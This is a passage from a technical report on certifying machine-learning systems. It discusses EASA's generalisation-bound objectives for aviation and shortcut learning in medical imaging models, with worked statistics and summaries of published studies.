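| LM-14 | Verify the generalisation bounds using the test data |
| SA-03 | Set metrics, target values and thresholds for checking the design assumptions in service |

For LM-13, EASA suggests tests with fog or snow, with inputs from outside the domain, and with "adversarial" cases, which it describes as cases that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the system's behaviour. This description is broader than the definition in the draft European cybersecurity standard because it sets no limit on the size of an alteration. EASA also considers formal proofs promising here, although so far they cover only small regions around individual inputs.

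Applicants choose most of the acceptable levels themselves, but they must justify their choices to an authority, as under the UN rules for driverless vehicles.

### What a generalisation bound says

A bound on the generalisation gap limits the difference between the error $E_{in}$ measured during development and the error $E_{out}$ expected in operation. EASA gives it the form

$$P\big(|E_{out}-E_{in}|<\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta.$$

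Here $\varepsilon$ is the applicant's claimed upper limit on the gap, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the claim false. A complete claim therefore has two numbers, such as "within 2 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence".

The easiest way to get such a claim is to test a finished model on data it has never seen. Suppose a runway detector processes $n$ independent pictures from the conditions in which it will work. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured error $\hat{E}$ is likely to fall from the true one:

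$$P\big(|\hat{E}-E_{out}|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.001 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, for 10,000 pictures,

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2\times 10{,}000}}\approx 0.0195.$$

If the detector gets 3% of the test pictures wrong, its true error lies between about 1% and 5%, at 99.9% confidence. This holds for any kind of model and any number of weights. It gets expensive quickly, because a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many pictures. (When errors are rare, exact calculations do better. If the detector makes 100 mistakes in 10,000, they put the upper limit at less than 1.4%, where Hoeffding's inequality gives almost 3%.)

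The other approach needs no test set. It uses the model's error on the training data and a measure of the capacity of the whole family of models from which training selects one. The measure is the VC dimension $d$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and it is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a model to fit every possible labelling. A family with a high VC dimension can fit random labels, so a low training error is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. For $N$ training examples, EASA gives the bound as

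$$|E_{out}-E_{in}|<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

A detector might come from a family with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a modern network, and be trained on one million pictures. EASA's formula would then allow a gap of 83 percentage points. Vapnik's own version, which has slightly larger terms, gives 130 points, although an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The developer would need about 27 billion labelled pictures to bring the gap in EASA's formula down to 2 points.

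The two results differ so much because the test-set bound applies to one model, fixed before the test, whereas the capacity bound has to hold for every model in the family at once. That includes models that memorise their training data and fail on everything else.

EASA says that capacity bounds for large networks are often too loose to use "without an unreasonable amount of training data", though it hopes for tighter ones. Until then, it accepts bounds from test data. EASA managed a research project for the European Commission, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), and says "generalisation guarantee" was one of its three subjects. A project report from EASA still lists areas that need further research before there are "efficient and practicable means of compliance".

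An applicant could meet both objectives with a bound too wide to be useful. A bound of 83 points is quantifiable, so it satisfies LM-04, and almost any test set will confirm it, as LM-14 requires. Verification under LM-14 is also circular if the applicant uses the same test data that produced the bound. A binding rule would have to either set a maximum width for the bound or require the applicant to use its upper end in the safety assessment. It would also have to specify when a second test set is necessary.

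The concept paper does include something close to the second option. Applicants should use the gap to set margins on the performance requirements. If the safety assessment can tolerate an error of 5% and the gap may be 2 percentage points, the detector must have an error of no more than 3% in development. If applicants find the margins too large, EASA expects them to tighten the bound or change the system's design.

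### Three billion hours without a failure

An error rate of 5% per picture seems far too high by aviation standards. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is one per billion flight hours. A detector that processes ten pictures a second with an error rate of 2% makes 720 errors an hour.

Most of those errors need not cause a failure, because the system can compare successive pictures and discard a runway that appears in only one of them. EASA asks applicants to analyse how such processing changes the probability of failure. As with repeated looks at a road sign, how much it helps depends on whether the errors in successive pictures are independent.

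Testing the complete system in flight avoids that question, but it would take too long to be practical for very low failure rates. By the calculation for trials without a failure, showing with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once per billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours. An airline group with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years to accumulate them.

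| Worst effect of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These figures support a restriction in the concept paper. EASA grades airborne components by the harm an error could do, with A for the most critical. It says it will at first accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B. Those two levels roughly correspond to the last two rows. EASA gives other reasons for the restriction, which are limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for the highest levels, and will revisit it later. A manufacturer could collect the hours in the first row by running a detector on airliners in normal service without connecting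 it to the controls.

Machine learning compares better with conventional software than it first appears, because conventional flight computers are not tested for three billion hours before approval either. Their approval rests on a disciplined process and on backup systems, and the billion-hour figure applies to the aircraft function as a whole. Machine learning is still at a disadvantage because there is much less experience to show that a disciplined training process produces safe models.

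### The assumption about future flights

Both kinds of bound assume that the data points are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the data the model will process in use, and either assumption can fail.

Pictures from the same flight are not independent, and neither are attacks that use the same mask. Suppose the 10,000 test pictures come from 50 landings, with 200 pictures from each. In the extreme case, where the model gets all the pictures from a landing right or all of them wrong, the test has only 50 independent cases and the margin widens from 2 points to 28. A test report should therefore give the numbers of landings, airports and days as well as the number of pictures.

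Overlap between training and test data can also make the measured error too low. EASA wants no data point in both sets for safety-related applications, but suggests that some shared data may be acceptable for less critical ones. If a fifth of the test pictures were also in the training data and the model gets all of those right, a true error of 5% is measured as 4%. That 1-point bias is half of the 2-point margin. This relaxation seems unwise, since the shared pictures can simply be left out of the count.

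EASA also warns that a developer who returns to training after seeing the test results may need a new test set. Reusing the same test set is fairly harmless if the developer finalises all the candidate models before testing any of them. Testing 100 models on the same 10,000 pictures and choosing the best widens the margin only from 1.95 to about 2.5 points. This calculation doesn't apply if the developer looks at the errors, changes the model and tests it again.

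The second half, that the test distribution matches the one in service, is harder to ensure. EASA mainly uses the operating domain for this. The applicant lists the conditions in which the whole system should work, then derives a more detailed list for the machine-learning part, which may include camera blur from vibration. Each parameter has a range, and one range may depend on another. The machine-learning part may have a narrower domain than the whole system. For instance, if the detector is designed only for good visibility, the rest of the system has to take over in fog.

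A claim limited to stated conditions is more useful for approval than one about "any circumstances". An authority can approve the detector for daylight landings on paved runways and extend the approval when the applicant has evidence for other conditions. The aircraft's operator also knows when not to use it. A weld classifier sold for "site A conditions" is limited in a similar way, but airlines are better placed than most buyers to respect such limits because pilots already work with approved limits on weather and runway length.

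Writing the list is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the domain and trace it to the neural network. EASA expects the parameters to come from industry standards. A joint group from the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International is working on one, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Its title describes it as a process standard, so it is unlikely to set a maximum generalisation gap.

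A list of ranges can specify which conditions may occur in a domain, but not how often each one occurs, and the average error depends on that frequency. Suppose a detector misreads 1% of daylight pictures and 20% of dusk pictures. If 5% of the test pictures show dusk, its average error is just under 2%. An airline that makes half of its landings at dusk will see an error of 10.5% without ever leaving the approved domain, so a bound that is correct for the test mix doesn't help that airline.

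### Covering the domain and watching for surprises

The remedy for the dusk problem is to report errors for separate parts of the domain. EASA asks applicants to look for regions where the error is high and mitigate them. It also asks them to evaluate performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", where the ODD (operational design domain) is the domain of the machine-learning part.

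Coverage is checked only for pairs of parameters because checking every combination would take far too many test pictures. Ten parameters divided into four ranges each give 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 cells. Every picture falls into 45 of them, so 10,000 evenly spread pictures put 625 in each cell. A bound that holds for all 720 cells at once, at 99.9% overall confidence, has a margin of about 11 percentage points. To cover every combination of all ten parameters, the applicant would have to fill more than a million cells, and most would be empty. Checking only pairs can therefore miss problems that need three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet runway and snow beside it.

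Pairs would have exposed the weld classifier's reliance on the lamp only if somebody had listed lighting as a parameter. EASA acknowledges this general difficulty with pictures, noting that it is impossible to codify all possible backgrounds.

For such data, it suggests using a second program, taken from the first Daedalean report, that estimates whether data belong to the expected distribution. The program should give a high probability for data from inside the distribution and a low one for data from outside. Testing it takes little work because it needs no labels. But a tester has to choose the outside data, and a program that identifies fog and night as outside data may still miss an unfamiliar runway marking. Makers of fake-fingerprint detectors have the same problem with new materials.

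A similar program can run in flight and alert the crew when the input leaves the domain, so that they or another system can take over. EASA treats this monitoring as simple for a few numerical sensors and much harder for video. Even a good monitor detects only unfamiliar inputs, so it would not alert the crew at dusk, which is inside the approved domain.

The last safeguard is monitoring after approval. Applicants decide in advance which data to record and set thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether their design assumptions still hold. Landing guidance suits this well. Once an aircraft is on the ground, its recorded track shows where the runway was, so the manufacturer can check the detector's outputs without manual image labelling. Comparing the recorded conditions with the test mix would also reveal mismatches such as that of the airline that lands at dusk. However, this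 evidence arrives only once the aircraft are already flying, which is one more reason to start with functions whose failure is not catastrophic.

### What happened when researchers repeated a famous test

A 2019 experiment gives some idea of how much a model's performance can drop when the same-distribution assumption fails, even when people try hard to satisfy it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 new images from the same photo-sharing site and had online workers check the labels again.

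They then tested a broad range of existing models. Accuracy was lower on the new pictures than on the original tests, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet. At 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.9 points for the usual ImageNet test of 50,000 pictures and 2 points for the 10,000 new ones, so sampling error cannot explain the fall on ImageNet.

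Models that did better on the old test pictures also did better on the new ones, and an extra point on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. This was evidence against one possible cause of the lower scores, that researchers had reused the old test for a decade and kept whatever models did well on it. If that were the cause, part of the progress on the old test should not have carried over to the new one. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

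How hard the new pictures were depended on how the researchers selected them. For each candidate picture, they recorded what share of the workers agreed that it showed the named object. The large drop in accuracy occurred on a version of the new test set with the same average agreement as the original. When they chose the pictures with the highest agreement, accuracy was slightly above the original score. The selection method, which most test reports would not mention, therefore changed accuracy by over ten points.

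In their 2020 paper *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained most of the drop. Only a limited number of workers had judged each picture, so the agreement scores were noisy, and matching on them had let in pictures that were harder than the originals. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The correction makes the models look better, but the regulator's task is no easier, because a careful team had tried to copy a distribution and failed, and other researchers took a year to find out why.

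The models kept their ranking, which raised the hope that ordinary accuracy could stand in for accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller and colleagues, tested this in 2021 on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on photographs from wildlife cameras. For many of these shifts, plotting the models' two accuracies against each other on suitably rescaled axes gave nearly a straight line, so one predicted the other. The relationship was much weaker in some other cases, including one set of tissue images from different hospitals.

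Even a perfect line would not replace a test in the new conditions, because the line's position is unknown until some models have been tested there. The line helps a developer choose between models but does not show an authority how accurate the chosen one will be.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Damien Teney and colleagues later reported real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. They warned that researchers who select models by ordinary accuracy may never see this pattern. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, from 2025, argues that a strong positive correlation between accuracy before and after the shift suggests that the new test data contain no shift that would penalise a shortcut.

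The weld example is consistent with this. The classifier that relies on the lamp is 95% accurate at site A and 80% accurate at site B. A rival that ignored the lamp, missed 36 of the 240 cracks at each site and raised 40 false alarms would be 92.4% accurate at both. A buyer who compared only the scores from site A would choose the first classifier, even though it is much less accurate at site B. The evidence therefore supports using ordinary accuracy as a rough guide when the new data are a slightly harder version of the old, but gives no reason to trust it when a cue the model relies on may disappear.

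### Discipline or false precision

The main reason to require bounds is that an applicant can't calculate one without specifying the metric, the sample size, the confidence level and the population the sample represents. Recorded flights could show a claim that a detector's error on daylight landings is below 5% to be wrong, whereas a claim that it "generalises well" is too vague to test. Smaller test sets also give wider margins, so a developer with 100 pictures must report a margin of 19 points.

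Critics can reply that a figure such as 99.9% is falsely precise because it covers only sampling error. Suppose an engineer thinks there is one chance in ten that conditions in service will differ enough from the test to matter. Her confidence in the claim about service should then be about 90%, and another million test pictures would hardly change it. Yet the report will give 99.9%, and a reader who was not there when the data were collected cannot see the one-in-ten risk it leaves out. The figure becomes more dangerous when somebody multiplies it by others in a safety assessment. EASA cautions that these errors are averages, and concedes in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to those in safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

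The critics are right about the confidence figure, but dropping the bound would remove the only well-founded part of the claim and leave the doubtful assumption in place. It makes more sense to require a bound from independent test data and have the applicant state how the test conditions were chosen and what evidence shows that they match those in service. The applicant can get some of that evidence by, for example, withholding all the landings from ten airports until the end. The drop in accuracy at those airports is a direct but rough measure of what the bound fails to cover. Ten airports are a small sample, however many pictures they supply. Capacity bounds add nothing useful for large networks at present, and an authority could stop accepting them without loss.

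### From guidance to rules

EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. Under the AI Act, aviation follows its own safety rules, and Article 108 amends those rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The terms of reference for EASA's work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis.

EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI for aviation in general. Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal was open for comment for three months and that a second one, planned for 2026, would add the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA was moving towards such requirements in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the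 Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds highly automated systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Generalisation bounds are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. A program that steers the aircraft influences what its camera records next, so its successive inputs are not independent, and pictures recorded while a pilot was flying may not resemble those recorded when the program is steering. The natural unit for a test would be a whole flight, so the sample size would again be on the scale of the 50 landings.

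It is uncertain whether the final rules will still require applicants to give a figure. One of the questions that EASA suggested to other authorities in September 2026 is how an applicant verifies that a model has the required "generalisation and robustness properties". An applicant could answer by describing its test process, without giving a figure. The objective in Issue 02 at least requires one, which an authority can then compare with the recorded flights.

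## Medical imaging: models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

A neural network can recognise which hospital took a chest X-ray almost without error. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, the network can predict pneumonia largely from the hospital rather than from the lungs. Researchers have found shortcuts in medical imaging models since at least 2018, including in the foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) of 2025 and 2026. They have tried most of the tests for shortcuts that a standard could prescribe.

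### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, then tested all three on X-rays held back from training.

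Their main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
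| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. They did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop in performance.

The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's, but 0.931 on the two groups together (last row). Pooling the patients must have made the test easier.

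### How a useless cue scores 0.86

The number of cases at each hospital explains why.

| Hospital | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |

Imagine a program that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a score of 1 and every NIH X-ray a score of 0. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20.1% of those without. The program ranks a pair correctly if the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and it ties if both come from the same hospital:

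$$\text{AUC}=0.915\times 0.799+\tfrac12\,(0.915\times 0.201+0.085\times 0.799)\approx 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues reported a score of 0.861 for such a program on their test images. This is higher than the score of any network in the first table when tested at a single hospital, although the program cannot distinguish a sick patient from a healthy one within either hospital.

The sum simplifies to a rule for any yes-or-no cue, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, also use. If a share $a$ of the sick patients and a share $b$ of the healthy ones have the cue, the cue alone scores

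$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(a-b).$$

A tester can work this out for any recorded cue before training a model.

About three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test compare patients from different hospitals. The network scored 0.931 overall but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals, so it must have ranked about 98% of those mixed pairs correctly. That ability doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, whose patients are all at the same hospital. A standard can remove this inflation of the overall score simply by requiring a separate result for each hospital.

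### Did the network really use the hospital?

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

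This shows that the hospital was easy to recognise, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC of the hospital alone | Network's AUC at the same two hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
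|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The second column applies the rule for a yes-or-no cue. As the hospital became a better predictor, the network's score at the two hospitals rose and its score in Indiana fell. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about nine points either way, so the order within the last column may be partly due to chance. But the gap between the last two columns was significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one. A developer who chose the network with the best internal score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

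### COVID-19 detectors and the worst possible dataset

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams took all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another. In the notation above, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so predicting from the source alone gives a perfect score of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a COVID-19 detector using 408 positive X-rays, which others had collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The detector did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. They then trained a detector on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region, but its performance also fell sharply on the first dataset.

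Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also remained when the test counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray, which rules out the explanation that some infected patients have normal lungs.

### Equal scores, different models

Badly collected data is not the only source of shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. The random numbers that start the training may affect which of these models the developer gets.

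Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random starting values used in the last stage of training. Their scores were almost the same on the ordinary test, but varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Some extra variation was to be expected because only 287 test images came from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

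Ten models for skin conditions, trained in the same way, also varied more within some skin types than overall, but this evidence is weaker. The extra variation seemed larger than chance would explain for one skin type but not for three others, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Under a standard, a certificate should therefore cover one trained model, not the training procedure that produced it. A manufacturer who retrains with the same code and data may get the same score on the ordinary test but a different score on images from a new camera. The stress tests have to be repeated for every retrained version, even when the ordinary score has not changed.

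### Answering without the picture

Newer systems take an image and a question, so the wording of the question can become a shortcut. The simplest check is to remove the image and see whether the system still answers correctly.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on image quizzes from medical journals, with and without the images. On one quiz, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Some of the score without images is legitimate, because the questions describe the patient and a good doctor could also guess from the description. The researchers therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. It may have memorised some answers, since many of the questions are online.

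An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% without images because it mostly declined to answer. Declining is the right response when the X-ray is missing, so a standard should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the researchers withheld the images. The team also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions it beat every leading model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Companies have since replaced most of these models, but a benchmark that a model can pass without the images will overstate the abilities of newer models too.

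Removing the image mainly tests whether the questions can be guessed without it, because a model that guesses well without an X-ray may still use one when it has it. To test whether a model does, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. In one version the right answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all its correct answers in the first version and change all of them in the second.

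Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the better models, changed 25.7% of its correct answers when it should have kept them and 48.4% when it should have changed them. The difference, 22.7 points, measures how far its answers depend on the finding in the image. A model that read the images perfectly would score 100, and one that ignored them would score zero. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, scored zero because it answered "yes" to every question. It was right on 47.9% of the full set of 2,548 questions, compared with 55.3% for a language model that received no images.

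Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. Anyone can download the weights of all eight systems, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. Swapping in another patient's X-ray also doesn't establish that a model uses signs of disease, because the new image may differ in its scanner, its markers and the tubes in the patient's chest, and a model can pass by relying on those differences.

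### Testing at other hospitals and on subgroups

External validation would have revealed the shortcuts in the pneumonia network and the COVID-19 detectors, without the tester having to suspect a particular cue. However, it misses any cue that is linked to disease in the same way at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is linked to disease at both the old and the new hospital, a model can rely on it and still pass.

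Chest drains are a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube to let the air out, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the tube. A model that only detects tubes would do well at any hospital whose X-rays include many treated patients, but it would fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

A standard that requires external validation must also specify how many sick patients the test set must include. If a model detects about 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity), estimating that figure to within five points takes about 140 sick patients, and the Indiana test set had 39. The manufacturer should also set the model's decision threshold before the test. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set to keep sensitivity at about 95%. That is reasonable in research, but a hospital can do the same only if it has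 enough labelled X-rays of its own.

Reporting results separately for X-rays with and without chest drains can reveal that a model relies on the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. It reports a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports.

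The smaller gap is not good evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. The researchers looked at five X-rays that stood out, and three of them contained a drain that the automatic labels had missed. Such errors put patients with drains in the group without them, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The metric can also hide reliance on drains. When a tester compares patients with drains only with each other, the drain cannot help the model rank them, so a network that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

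It would be better to ask for two error rates at the product's own threshold: the share of collapsed lungs it misses in patients without a drain, and the share of patients with a drain but no collapsed lung for whom it raises a false alarm. Both rates would be high for a network that only detects drains.

### Changing the cue

In the X-ray equivalent of the lamp test for welds, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. The detector's estimated odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. Of all these tests, swapping gives the most direct evidence that a model relies on a feature, though a standard would need many pairs of images.

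*RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a disease to a healthy X-ray. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. This suggests that the models use shortcuts but does not prove it, because the program may alter more than it is meant to. Two foundation models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whichever disease the program added, which could be a shortcut in the models or a trace left by the editing.

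A dataset can also be tested for shortcuts before anyone trains a product on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one named cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the sick from the healthy, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection. It found none in three collections that medical professionals had curated, but it can detect only the cues for which somebody has built a network.

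### Looking inside the model

Attribution maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. DeGrave and colleagues knew which cues to swap because their maps highlighted the markers, corners and diaphragm in some X-rays, as well as the lungs. But a map cannot identify what the model found in a highlighted area. Most regions of an X-ray reveal the hospital, so a highlighted patch over the lungs may mean pneumonia or the texture of a particular scanner. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), networks can also use cues that people cannot see, which no reviewer would recognise on a map.

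Other methods identify the cue in words. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one of the main concepts a model used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models for tissue images and found that all of them strongly represent the medical centre an image came from. A probe is a small model trained to predict a cue, such as the hospital, from a larger model's internal values. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, in that study, probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model.

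A model can encode a cue without relying on it. Suppose a model records both the cloudiness of the lungs and the style of the marker, and its last step multiplies the first by two and the second by zero. A probe could recover the marker style perfectly, but swapping markers would never change the diagnosis. The pathology study also examined the model's mistakes, which are better evidence of reliance than its probe results. When a model confused two types of cancer, the images involved came disproportionately from the same centre, which should not happen if the centre has no influence on the answer.

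A probe that finds nothing proves little either. He and colleagues studied how to remove private information from the internal values of imaging models, and their argument applies equally to shortcuts. Take 100 patients and a model with a single internal value:

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 3 (40 patients) | 0 (10 patients) |
| No collapsed lung | 8 (10 patients) | 5 (40 patients) |

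The average is 4 both for patients with a drain and for those without, so the best straight-line probe gives everyone the same answer, and the model seems to have no record of drains. Yet within each row, the value always shows whether a patient has a drain. On real chest X-rays, He and colleagues removed the average difference between patients with and without a chest tube, and could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A standard that uses probes should therefore require separate runs on sick and healthy patients, and should not accept a failed probe as proof that the model lacks the information.

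No combination of these tests can show that a model is free of shortcuts. When a cue accompanies the disease in every image a laboratory has, the laboratory will find it only if somebody thinks to look for it, as with the position of the stars and moons. A test report can only list the cues the tester examined and how much each one affected the model's answers. This list is still useful to a buyer, who may know of a cue that it omits.

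### What regulators ask for

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. One is that training and test data should be independent, and it lists the patient, the site and the way the data were acquired as possible sources of dependence. Taking this seriously means testing at a hospital that supplied no training data. But each principle is only a short paragraph, and none specifies how many hospitals to test at, which metric to use or what score is good enough.

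The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detail in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, also from January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups as well as overall, and explain how they kept test data separate from development data. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final.

BS 30440:2023 is a British specification for validating AI in health care, written so that an auditor can check a product against it. It covers the product's life from the first idea to monitoring in use. An auditor could easily check whether a manufacturer had listed the suspected shortcut cues and tested each one. A limit on a cue's effect is harder to standardise, because a specification for all of health care covers products with very different risks.

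Public records suggest that testing at several hospitals was uncommon in the recent past. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's summaries for 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. Of these summaries, 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site. Only 41 gave the number of sites, with 12 listing one or two and 29 (22% of all the devices) listing three or more. Some manufacturers may have tested at more sites without saying so. The count is also old, as the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025. Even so, a hospital usually could not find out whether a product had been tested elsewhere, and requiring every summary to give the result at each site would cost manufacturers very little.

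### Is performance everywhere the wrong goal?

Some researchers think external validation is the wrong test. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (Futoma et al., 2020) argues that a model can be valuable at one hospital without working at others. Alexey Youssef and colleagues went further in a 2023 article titled *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and practices, and these change over time, so a good result in Indiana last year is weak evidence of how a model will perform in New York next year.

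About one in three of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about one in 80 of NIH's, so the same shadow on a lung should lead to a different estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each hospital. When Zech and colleagues applied a network trained at one of these hospitals to X-rays from the other, its predicted probabilities were badly wrong. A hospital can correct this with its own data, but not with tests done at other hospitals.

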